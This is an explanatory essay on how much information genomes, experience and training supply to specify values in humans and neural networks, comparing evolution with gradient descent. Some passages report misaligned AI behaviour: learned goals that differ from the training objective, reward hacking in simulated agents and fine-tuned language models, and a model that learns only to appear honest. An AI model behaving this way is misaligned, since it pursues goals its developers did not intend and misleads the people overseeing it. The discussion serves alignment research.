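# Genome, experience and selection compared with neural network training: how values get specified

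## What is being compared, and what does it mean to specify values in bits?

Humans and neural networks both end up with something like values, but by different routes. Natural selection shaped the human genome, the genome directs the growth of a brain, and the brain then learns for decades among other people. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts as code and a large set of arbitrary numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the network behaves roughly as its developers want. People who work on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, often compare the two routes, mainly to judge how hard value specification will be. Value specification covers everything a learner must receive to end up with particular values.

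A human genome has roughly 3 billion bases, as Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). Each base is one of four letters and so takes 2 bits to record, which makes the total about 750 megabytes. Much of that concerns the upkeep of cells and has nothing to do with the mind, yet whatever is innate in hunger, fear or love of one's children came mostly through the genome. Whether an AI developer could also get by with supplying so little information depends on what else a human being has to work with (a body, parents, a language) and on what in an AI's training does the job of each of those things.

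### From genome to adult

Selection acts on differences between genomes, which arise from copying errors and sexual recombination. Variants whose carriers leave more surviving offspring become more common. This process favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Organisms don't need to know about inclusive fitness for selection to favour it.

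In *The Genomic Code* (2024), Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney argue that the genome cannot hold enough information to list the number, position and type of every cell. They consider the popular comparison to a blueprint misleading because distinct parts of a blueprint match distinct parts of the building. A DNA sequence directly fixes which molecules bind to it and how readily. Those affinities steer gene activity, and the chemistry of the growing tissue determines much of the rest of development. Mitchell and Cheney liken evolution to an encoder that compresses an organism's form into a compact code, and development to the decoder that expands it. For the brain, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the code as general wiring rules, which produce both innate priors (built-in expectations and tendencies) and the mechanisms by which a person learns. *Building functional and mechanistic models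 of cortical computation* (2025) points out that in at least some species, the wiring gives an animal working abilities before learning has changed any synapse.

Lifetime learning means the changes that learning makes in one brain between birth and death. None of these changes are written back into the genome, so the child of two spider experts still has to learn about spiders from scratch. Selection is therefore a slow outer loop that searches over learners, and each learner's lifetime learning is an inner loop. Innate circuits supply part of the teaching signal for this learning by responding to things like pain, sweetness or a smiling face. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly innate steering subsystem, which produces drives and rewards.

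Culture passes between brains without going through genes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), borrows the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of a bean that poisons people unless the cook follows a long, exact procedure. Nobody works out the procedure alone in one lifetime, because finding it took generations of trial and error. Children copy it from adults, much as they pick up manners and moral rules.

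### From code to finished weights

A developer first writes code that fixes the network's architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect) and its learning algorithm. The network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, usually start random. The developer also gathers data and chooses a loss function, which scores how far an output fell short, or a reward function, which turns what happens into a signal that strengthens or weakens behaviour.

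Gradient descent adjusts the weights. For each batch of data, it calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, the weights w become w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to all the weights, and η sets the size of the step. The developer stops after very many steps, and the finished weights are the model that people use.

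Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large corpus, mostly text written by people. Post-training then shapes the model's conduct with demonstrations, preferences and rewards. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model is trained to score well with it. Other rewards come from tasks such as mathematics or programming. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explains in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that a model may take thousands of steps on such a task before anything grades the result, and that this one grade then serves as the training signal for every step.

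### Bits and description length

An information channel is any route by which information reaches the finished mind. Channels include the genome, experience and culture for humans, and code, reward signals and the text corpus for artificial minds. Comparing them requires a common unit, usually the bit.

One bit is the information that rules out half of the possibilities. Finding a particular square on a chessboard takes six yes-or-no questions, because halving 64 six times leaves one. In general, picking one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. A rater who chooses the better of two answers supplies at most one bit, so a million such choices carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. That total, the channel's information budget, is only an upper limit. A commenter on John Wentworth's *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* gives the example of a high-capacity line to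 someone who speaks another language, where plenty of bits get through but still have to be translated.

The description length of a thing is the number of bits in its shortest specification. When the specification is a computer program, this length is called Kolmogorov complexity. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits, while one short line of code can produce a million letters that alternate between H and T.

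Conditional description length is the number of bits needed to describe something to a receiver who already has other information. A comment on the LessWrong post *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* gives an example. A language model may well represent "elephant" along one or very few directions in its internal activations, so a single 16-bit number could pick out the concept. An alien who had never heard of elephants would learn nothing about them from that number.

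Write K(V) for the description length of some set of values, and K(V | T) for what remains to be specified once the receiver has a body of text T. Then, up to a small constant,

K(V) ≤ K(T) + K(V | T).

K(V | T) can be tiny even when K(V) is large, if the text T already contains most of the information needed to specify V. Much of the disagreement about whether values are "simple" comes from people assuming different T.

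The LessWrong essay *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* puts that complexity at between a hundred megabytes and a terabyte, though both figures are guesses. The upper figure is the size of a library of ten thousand thick, well-illustrated books on medicine, sociology and a hundred or so other subjects. The lower figure is based on how much a competent zookeeper or parent might have to read, and it explicitly assumes access to a large language model. The essay leaves the model's size out of the total because developers will build one anyway.

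The genome's 750 megabytes are conditional too, though people who cite the figure seldom mention it. The sequence produces a person only inside an egg cell, in a womb, with physics and chemistry that it does not describe. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* allows that a computer could in principle start from the genome and some basic biochemistry, simulate whole human societies and read off their values, but only with an absurd amount of computation. A short description may be of little use to a receiver without the computing power to unpack it.

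### Drives, learned values and intended values

The word "values" covers at least three different things in this debate, and their description lengths need not be close.

The genome builds innate drives. In the case of spiders, Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests in his interview with Patel that evolution may have supplied only a flinch at something small, dark and high in contrast that moves quickly towards the body. He is drawing on Byrnes's theory, which he calls very speculative. An adult who shudders when told there is a spider on his back, or who avoids the cellar, has learned responses that go well beyond this flinch. The genome does not specify cellars or the English word "spider". In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner claims more generally that the genome cannot directly address the vast majority of the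 concepts people learn.

An adult's learned values come from those drives together with upbringing, culture and reflection, and they vary far more than genomes do. Another commenter on Wentworth's talk contrasts Stone Age values with modern ones, a gap that is hard to attribute to genes alone. Wentworth distinguishes human values from their "generators", relatively simple machinery that takes in a lot of data from the world and produces complex values. A short specification of the drives therefore doesn't limit the complexity of what an adult cares about, because the experience that shaped those values has a long description of its own.

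Intended values are the values a developer wants a model to have. No company wants an assistant that feels hunger or fears spiders, so intended values need not copy human drives or match any particular adult's values. OpenAI publishes its intentions in the Model Spec, and *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites the August 2026 version. Honesty is a convenient example. The developer wants the assistant to tell a user that his business plan has a flaw, even though praise would please him more.

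That wish can be written down in a sentence, but getting it into the weights is harder because the usual training signal records something else. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that developers who use RLHF substitute preferences for values, relying on an economic theory in which people's choices reveal what they value. According to the RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a reward model then compresses honesty, helpfulness, tone, length and even the annotator's culture into a single number. A rater who picks a frank answer over a flattering one may have liked that it was honest or that it was shorter, and the one bit recorded from her choice doesn't show which.

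### Too few bits, or a small genome?

Two arguments start from this arithmetic and reach opposite conclusions.

One argument, called here the too-few-bits argument, is that the space of possible goals is enormous and only a tiny part of it is compatible with human values. Each bit of relevant information halves the space, so narrowing it to that part takes a certain number of bits. If training supplies fewer, the model may end up with any of the goals that remain. Wentworth describes the central challenge of alignment in roughly these terms, as getting enough bits about human values to narrow the search. The premise that many bits are needed comes from the complexity of value thesis. Yudkowsky states in *Complexity of value* (2016) that an AI would need a large amount of data in its preferences to do the right things without looking at humans any further.

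Wenjun Cao, in *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), gives a formal version for human feedback. What people want passes first into their judgments and then into the labels they give, and neither stage can transmit more than a limited amount. Suppose there are M possible targets, all equally likely and distinct enough that an answer right for one is wrong for the rest, and suppose that the feedback carries at most C bits about which target is the true one. Then any learner, however clever, errs with probability at least

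1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

With about a million possible targets (M), log₂ M is about 20. If the capacity C is 9 bits, the learner is wrong at least half the time. Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot reduce the error below this minimum as long as the capacity and the complexity of the values stay fixed. The mathematics is standard, and the conclusion depends on the assumptions. If further labels gave new information about the same target, C would grow and the minimum error would fall. The proof also assumes that the learner starts with no idea which target is more likely, which is hardly true of a model that has been trained on a great deal of human writing.

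A more sweeping version, which *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* attributes to Arvan (2024), is that reliable alignment is provably impossible, partly because the data are finite and the number of misaligned functions is infinite. This argument seems to imply that children can't reliably learn values either, since their experience is also finite. Yet children mostly come to share many of the values around them, so something besides the amount of data must favour some functions over others.

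The small-genome argument builds on that success. It holds that whatever is innate in human values had to fit in the genome alongside the instructions for livers and bones. People learn the rest from their surroundings, and an AI can have data about those surroundings too, so the part that someone must deliberately specify is small. In a question after Wentworth's talk, someone suggested that the generators of human values are at most as complex as some tens or hundreds of rough face detectors. Patel estimates that a reward function takes about a line of Python and that evolution needed perhaps a thousand such lines.

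As stated, the two arguments can both be right. Wentworth reconciles them by noting that learned values may have a very long description while the drives that generate them have a short one. He suggests that, in principle, if a developer worked out those drives, they could feed an AI data like the data humans grow up with, and it would arrive at human values to within the ordinary variation between people. But nobody has written the drives down, and knowing that their description would fit on a memory stick does not tell a developer what they are.

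Both arguments depend on a correspondence between the channels that shape human values and those that shape a model's. When people apply the too-few-bits argument to labels and rewards, they treat those as the route by which values get in and leave out the pretraining corpus. The small-genome argument pairs the genome with whatever the developer writes by hand, and childhood with data that the model will get anyway. Other pairings lead to other conclusions. Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, matches the genome to the training code, and on that view 750 megabytes is far more than engineers would write for the purpose. Others liken evolution to pretraining. The genome would then correspond to weights already trained on a huge corpus, and its small size would be little guide to how much post-training has to add. Sutskever thinks pretraining is an attempt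 to play the role of both evolution and a person's early years, with big differences from each. If so, no single human channel corresponds to it.

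## What does the genome correspond to: trained weights, source code or a starting point?

What the small size of the genome implies for AI depends on which part of AI training the genome resembles. People mainly draw one of three comparisons: evolution with the whole training run, the genome with source code, or evolution with pretraining alone. Each comparison implies a different origin for a model's values.

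### Three mappings

The training-run mapping pairs evolution with the whole of training and the human mind with the finished model. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to explain how a model could end up with a goal that nobody gave it. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer. If the model it produces also searches for ways to achieve some objective, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and its objective need not match the one in training. In their toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that pursues red things does just as well there as one that pursues doors, and the two behave differently only when the doors are blue. In their example from nature, selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness in humans, but people don't much care how common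 their gene variants become, and some choose not to have children.

Yudkowsky draws a far stronger conclusion from the same pairing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that alignment methods based on gradient descent will fail. Their main argument, according to *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, is the comparison with evolution. Selection shaped people purely for reproduction, yet people use condoms, so they see no reason to expect training a language model to go any better. Buckman makes the same pairing for different reasons in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He points out that neural networks have separate phases of training and use, which human learning seems to lack, and that pretraining uses text on the scale of the whole internet.

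Hubinger and colleagues claim much less for the analogy. They warn in a footnote that it won't hold up under intense scrutiny, and they offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. It works well enough as an existence proof, since one case is enough to show that a search for one thing can produce minds that want another. But Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on how often this happens, which one case can't establish.

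The source-code mapping comes from Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Using the example of an AI that learns to play Pac-Man, he pairs the genome with the repository of code that trains and runs the agent, a lifetime of learning with the training run, and an adult's way of thinking and acting with the trained agent. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers who wrote the code, not to any part of training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also rejects evolution as a model for AI training and contrasts it with what animals learn within a lifetime.

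Replying to a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes says that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, by searching over things like brain architectures and reward functions. He says a rival school, including the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, gives lifetime learning a smaller role, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school than to him. So some of the disagreement over what the genome corresponds to is the long-standing disagreement about how much of the mind is innate.

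The starting-point mapping compares evolution with pretraining alone. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described it to Patel in the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy is wary of comparing AI with animals, because animals come with a great deal built in and developers don't know how to rerun evolution. Developers can instead train a network to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy calls this pretraining "crappy evolution" because it gives the model enough built-in knowledge and intelligence for reinforcement learning to work on.

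Patel objected that evolution has to pass everything through DNA, whereas a model's weights already are the brain. A sperm or an egg contains no brain, so a new one has to grow. He thought evolution was closer to finding an algorithm for lifetime learning. Later, making the strongest case he could for the view of the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, he said that evolution gives people a way to find knowledge, not really the knowledge itself, which would make it unlike pretraining.

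Karpathy granted much of this. He answered that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills the network with knowledge, and it builds circuits for general skills, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples. He suspects that the knowledge makes models rely too much on memory, and he would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". He therefore ends up defending mainly a comparison between evolution and the skill-building half of pretraining.

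| Mapping | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of the genome | Counterpart of lifetime learning | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The whole training run | None of its own; the weights come closest | Whatever the finished model learns in use | Hubinger and colleagues, as a loose analogy; Yudkowsky; Buckman |
| Source code | Engineers who write and revise the code | The code, including the architecture and reward function | The training run | Byrnes; Pope, for lifetime learning |
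| Starting point | Pretraining | The pretrained weights | Post-training and learning in use | Karpathy, against objections from Patel |

### What the search edits and what it keeps

Evolution selects among genomes, so it can affect a brain only through the instructions for growing one. Gradient descent changes a network's weights directly, and the weights are the finished product. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) makes a similar distinction in neuroscience. Learning can act directly on synapses, the connections between neurons, while evolution acts on the rules for wiring them up. If the processes are compared by what they change, gradient descent corresponds to lifetime learning, and the genome corresponds to source code rather than to the weights a training run produces.

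This matters for values because selection could make people want something only by changing how they learn or what they find rewarding. Hubinger and colleagues point out that early humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA to care about genetic fitness as such, since nothing in their experience could have shown them that DNA existed. A drive towards food needs much less specification because people can smell and taste food.

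A language model, by contrast, encounters the concept of honesty throughout its training text. Evolution's failure to make people care about genetic fitness is therefore poor evidence that gradient descent will fail to make a model care about a concept it already has, though it is also no evidence that gradient descent will succeed.

Each human generation also grows its brains from scratch, because the genome does not store what people learn during their lives. The members of a generation together take many billions of learning steps, but as Pope describes it, all that remains is a slight change in how common various traits are. Each step of gradient descent starts with the weights that the previous step left, so in this respect training looks more like one lifetime than a series of generations.

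Replacing one model with another is somewhat like passing from one generation to the next. If the new network starts from random weights, it inherits the old one's code, usually with improvements, but not what the old one learned. This fits the comparison between genome and source code well, but not perfectly, because developers also reuse the text corpus and can use an older model to grade a newer one's answers. Parents and culture pass on learning to children in a similar way.

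The starting-point mapping fits less well here. Post-training begins with all the pretrained weights, so the network doesn't have to be regrown from a compact code. Zador makes this point about transfer learning, in which engineers start with a network trained on one task and train it for another. They typically copy all or a large part of its connections, which is far more than a genome could hold. He thinks that training a network has to accomplish what both evolution and lifetime learning do. He suggests that supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples, could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution".

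But in-context learning favours the training-run mapping. A pretrained model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Gradient descent produced the procedure for this during pretraining, without any engineer writing it, and Patel compares that with how evolution produced the human ability to learn. Whatever the model picks up is lost when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves it. On both tests so far, pretraining followed by a conversation looks a good deal like evolution followed by a lifetime.

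That is a difficulty for Byrnes, who argued in 2021 that people would go on designing learning algorithms by hand. He reasoned that automated search suits programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated for a person to write, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms need a lot of computation and rest on a few simple principles. He allowed that GPT-3, an early large language model, learns in a sense as information passes through its layers, but he didn't think this was the right kind of learning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. People constantly update what they know while they work on a problem, and he wrote that a person who couldn't do so would be like an amnesiac. This reply is weaker the more a model can learn within its context.

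### How large is the genome?

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which take up about 775 megabytes at 2 bits each. Patel spoke of "three gigabytes of DNA", a common figure that comes from storing each base as a one-byte text character, which uses four times as much space as a base needs.

Most of this sequence probably does little for the organism. Rands and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked for stretches with fewer insertions and deletions than chance would produce, a sign that selection has been removing changes there. They estimated that these stretches make up 8.2 per cent of the genome, which is about 250 million base pairs, or 64 megabytes. That includes sequence needed for the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. Looser definitions of "functional" give much higher shares.

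Zador compares the genome with the wiring of the brain. He takes 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand synapses each, so about 10¹⁴ synapses in total. To say which neuron a synapse connects to, one has to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, and this takes

log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits.

A full list of connections would therefore need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits (460 terabytes), even without recording how strong each connection is. The whole genome is about 600,000 times too small to hold this list, a gap Zador rounds to six orders of magnitude. If only the 64 megabytes count, the genome is about seven million times too small and has one bit for every 200,000 synapses.

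This rules out a genome that lists the connections one by one, but not one that fixes much of the wiring by rule. The short rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. In very small animals, even a list would fit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 100 million base pairs. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a table of all its possible connections would take around 90,000 bits, and that its genome could hold about 200 million.

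Zador notes that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of the human genome, so an upper limit on genome size doesn't explain why the human one is small. He suggests that a limited genome may even be useful, since it favours general wiring rules over rules that fit only one situation.

Two AI systems from the same conversation give a rough idea of the size of source code and trained weights. Karpathy had recently written nanochat, a minimal imitation of ChatGPT. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, by the blogger Zvi, gives its length as 8,000 lines of code, which would be about a third of a megabyte at 40 characters a line. Patel mentioned the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

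| Object | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Code of nanochat | 0.3 megabytes |
| Part of the human genome under selection | 64 megabytes |
| Whole human genome | 775 megabytes |
| Weights of Llama 3 (70 billion) | 140 gigabytes |
| List of all connections in a human brain | 460 terabytes |

The whole genome is about 2,400 times as large as nanochat and 180 times smaller than Llama's weights, so in proportion it is nearer to the weights. The part under selection is about 200 times as large as nanochat and 2,200 times smaller than the weights, so it is nearer to the code. Nanochat's 8,000 lines also leave out the large software libraries it relies on. Size alone therefore doesn't show whether the genome is more like source code or weights, but the genome is far too small to contain a finished human brain in the way that a file of weights contains a finished model.

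### What newborn animals can already do

The behavior of newborn animals suggests that the genome supplies more than a learning algorithm and some rewards, even if it can't list the synapses. Karpathy's example is a zebra that runs after its mother a few minutes after birth, which leaves hardly any time for learning. Zador mentions colts that walk within hours and spiders that are ready to hunt from the start. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds turtles that head for the sea when they hatch.

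Deer mice provide further evidence that behavior can be innate. Related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and Zador reports that pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from her. Other traits depend on both the genome and experience. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore an open area, so the tendency to make such maps is innate, but what goes on the map depends on where they are. Zador also warns that humans are an outlier, with a longer period of immaturity than perhaps any other animal, so the deer mice are weaker evidence about human values than about what genomes can do in general.

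Shuvaev and colleagues tried to reproduce with artificial networks how so few bits can specify working behaviour. One network does the task, and a much smaller one, which stands for the genome, generates its weights. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules that a real neuron carries on its surface. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair sets all the weights in the large network.

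Training goes round in a loop. The researchers train the large network for a while, adjust the small one so that it reproduces the improved weights, generate the large network again from the result, and start over. In their first experiment they did this 500 times. They write the aim as a cost to minimise,

J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where G is the artificial genome, E₀(G) is the error of the large network before it has any training of its own, and H(G) is the amount of information in the genome. The number γ sets how heavily a larger genome counts against the result. In practice they fixed the size of the genome and reduced the error as far as they could.

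The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 parameters and the genome had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. Before any further training, the generated network got 94 per cent of new digits right, compared with 10 per cent for a random network and about 98 per cent for a fully trained one. Even a genome of 613 parameters gave 79 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the genome had captured particular connections and not just a suitable mix of strong and weak ones.

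Colour photographs in ten categories were harder to classify. With 92-fold compression, the network began at 76 per cent accuracy, compared with 89 per cent after full training. In the video game BeamRider, performance before training remained good until compression reached about 3,500-fold.

The inherited wiring gave these networks a better start, but after that they learned no faster than random ones. It also did not always help with a new task. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes. But a genome trained on the colour photographs prepared a network for reading house numbers as well as the full set of weights did, although it was 92 times smaller.

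The result most relevant to values comes from a simulated cheetah rewarded for running forward. Without compression, it typically found some odd way to score, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. Developers call this reward hacking, which means collecting the reward in a way they didn't intend. Cheetahs with a compressed genome ran normally from the first episode. When the researchers raised gravity by half, these cheetahs also adapted faster than those that had inherited all their weights. Shuvaev and colleagues think compression discouraged solutions that worked only under special conditions. However, the compression here was only about fivefold, and the learning curves come from four training runs.

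*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a related effect in networks that gained new modules as they learned more tasks. The newest modules had noticeably less regular wiring than the older ones when the networks learned their weights directly, but all the modules stayed about equally regular when a small genome generated the weights. This supports the idea that compression favours simple wiring, though simple wiring doesn't necessarily produce the behaviour a developer wants.

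These experiments show that a short code can produce a network that works before it learns, but not that natural selection could find such codes. Shuvaev and colleagues adjusted both networks by gradient descent and let trained weights shape the next genome, and they acknowledge that this makes the process Lamarckian (the offspring inherit what the parents learned) and biologically unrealistic. Real development also involves chance, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a later version in which the genome stores a range of likely values for each connection instead of a fixed one. A compression of a few thousandfold is also far less than the 600,000-fold that a complete human wiring list would require.

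Even so, they make it hard to argue that evolution passes on only an algorithm. Zvi made this objection to Patel, arguing that evolution supplies a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of particular kinds of knowledge, in remarkably few bits. Such a seed might work as it does in Zador's hypothetical fruit-eating animal, which could inherit a tendency to look for trees but would still have to learn where the fruit grows. Patel is still right about most of what an adult knows, because the genome is too small to hold it.

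The source-code mapping can accommodate innate wiring with a small change. Training code normally sets the weights before learning starts, usually at random, but they don't have to be random. Engineers already build in some structure through the architecture. Zador's example is the convolutional network, whose wiring uses the fact that an object remains the same wherever it appears in an image. With this change, the genome corresponds to code for a learning algorithm and its rewards, together with a heavily compressed set of starting weights. Pretrained weights are also a starting point, but they contain much that a person would have to learn.

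### Developers also choose code by its results

Even if the genome is mostly like code, defenders of the evolution analogy can reply that developers choose code by its results. A company tries an architecture or a reward function, looks at the resulting model, and keeps whatever worked. In this version of the analogy, the AI industry corresponds to evolution, the code to genes and the weights to brains. The company wants a helpful and honest model just as selection favoured fitness, and both code and genes can influence values only through a long process of learning.

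Reading a reward function doesn't tell a developer what a network will come to care about after months of training.

The reply is fair. The source-code mapping changes where the gap between fitness and human desires falls in the analogy, but what a company selects for can still differ from what its models end up valuing. For example, a company that keeps whichever model gives honest-looking answers may keep one that has only learned to look honest.

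This comparison is much looser, though. Byrnes points out that engineers try to understand how a thing works, form hypotheses and test them, as the Wright brothers did when they studied soaring birds. Selection worked without hypotheses, on what Zador describes as countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. A company trains a small number of large models and can change a reward function for a reason. It can also test a model partway through training and stop if it finds a problem, though the tests may miss one.

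So the evolution analogy is still useful as a warning about choosing by results, but the human case is no basis for estimating how far a model's values will stray from what its developers intended. Byrnes doesn't claim that his mapping makes alignment easier. He expects it to be hard to get a model to adopt the intended goal whether people design the learning algorithm or an automated search finds it, and he says he has no idea which would be safer.

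## Does natural selection correspond to gradient descent, and how much does each learn per step?

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve something through many small changes, and in a simple case they are provably equivalent. To compare how they specify values, though, we also need to know what each process changes in a single step and how much information that step can use.

### One generation and one update

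In each generation, selection depends only on how many offspring an organism leaves. If a man with unusually sharp eyes dies young because he was fearless around snakes, his death removes his copies of the genetic variants behind both traits. Sexual reproduction partly compensates by shuffling variants into new combinations, so over many generations a variant spreads or dwindles according to its average effect in many different bodies.

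Gradient descent targets its corrections much more precisely than natural selection does. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a gradient, works backwards through the layers from the error in the network's output and produces a separate number for every weight. A model with 70 billion weights therefore gets 70 billion corrections from one batch of data. In the man's case, this would be like correcting the fearlessness and leaving the eyesight alone.

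However, the procedure calculates all 70 billion corrections from the same batch and the current weights, so they aren't independent, and together they can't add more information about the world than the batch contains.

Random mutation can also follow a gradient without anyone calculating it. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyse a procedure that adds a small random number to every weight of a single network. If the loss doesn't rise, the procedure keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise restores the old weights. For very small mutations, the weights x then move according to

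dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + noise,

where U is the loss and σ is the typical size of a mutation. Over many runs the noise averages out, which leaves gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The result doesn't even need a population.

The noise is a serious problem in a large network. Typically, only about 1/√n of the length of a random change to n weights lies along the gradient, which is one part in 30,000 for a billion weights. Whitelam and colleagues also limit their claim to this simplest kind of evolution, noting that schemes with populations of communicating networks, or with mutations that alter a network's structure, don't reduce to simple gradient descent. Natural selection differs from the simplest kind because it acts on populations that exchange genes, and because a DNA letter can't change by a tiny amount.

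The theorem also applies only to what the mutations change, which in animals is the genome. So at best, selection roughly follows the gradient of reproductive success with respect to genes, not synapses.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Some researchers now train language models by something closer to evolution. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, start with a pretrained model and make 30 slightly different copies by adding random noise to all its weights. They score each copy on a task and then combine the noise, giving more weight to the copies that did better:

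θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ.

Here θ stands for the model's weights, N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise in copy n, Zₙ is that copy's score relative to the average, and α sets the size of the step. Few people expected 30 copies to be enough for a model with billions of weights, because earlier work had used 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million.

The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights solved 10 per cent of the puzzles before fine-tuning and 60.5 per cent afterwards. It solved at most 32.5 per cent when trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

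That large advantage may not replicate. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), the two methods came within 3 to 4 percentage points of each other, and the paper suggests that different implementations or settings may explain the discrepancy. It also reports that evolutionary strategies lead to catastrophic forgetting. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) summarises that work as finding the forgetting in two small models and attributing it to updates that were larger and spread over more of the weights than GRPO's.

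It is still surprising that the method works at all, because in a model with billions of weights, nearly every random perturbation is almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the loss (*Hyper-ES*, 2026). *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that a model can improve steadily even when the perturbed copies are no better than their parent. The random part of an update can be orders of magnitude larger than the useful part and do little harm, as long as it is small enough that the curvature of the reward surface doesn't significantly reduce the reward. The gain per step levels off at about 30 copies.

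*Hyper-ES* treats the random part as more of a problem, because it can accumulate over many updates and carry the model far from its pretrained weights. These findings are compatible, since a drift that doesn't lower Countdown scores may still damage abilities that Countdown doesn't test. This would fit the reports of forgetting.

Qiu's method also shows that fine-tuning may change billions of weights using little feedback. Qiu and colleagues store only a random seed for each perturbation, since the noise can be regenerated from it. Someone with the pretrained model, the settings, the seeds and the scores could rebuild the fine-tuned model. The seeds contain no information about the task, and a hundred rounds with 30 copies produce only 3,000 scores, or 6 kilobytes at 16 bits each.

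Most of this work starts from pretrained models, so it provides little evidence about how fast evolution could build a mind from nothing. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reduces the computing resources the search needs by building each perturbation from two thin matrices. In one test of next-token prediction, this method reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for backpropagation, so it can also work on tasks other than puzzles with a final score.

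These methods perturb the finished weights directly, with no genome in between, and score the resulting behaviour, so despite the name they are closer to gradient descent than to natural selection. Qiu and colleagues report one result that bears on values. When they rewarded concise answers, models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless a penalty was added, while models trained with evolution strategies still behaved reasonably. They think this is because evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of similar models, which is harder to exploit than a single model. If others confirm the result, the same reward can lead to different conduct depending on the search method.

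### How many bits can selection add in a generation?

Suppose that each pair of parents has 16 offspring and the population stays the same size. On average 2 of the 16 go on to reproduce, so selection has narrowed the possibilities by a factor of eight, and

log₂(16/2) = 3 bits.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, gives the general form of the limit, which he first derived in 1995. If each pair has N offspring, a species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a figure of roughly 1 bit for mammals and stresses that this is the total for the whole gene pool. If one variant raises the number of offspring by 50 per cent and another by 1 per cent, animals with only the first will often outbreed animals with only the second, so the weaker variant spreads slowly.

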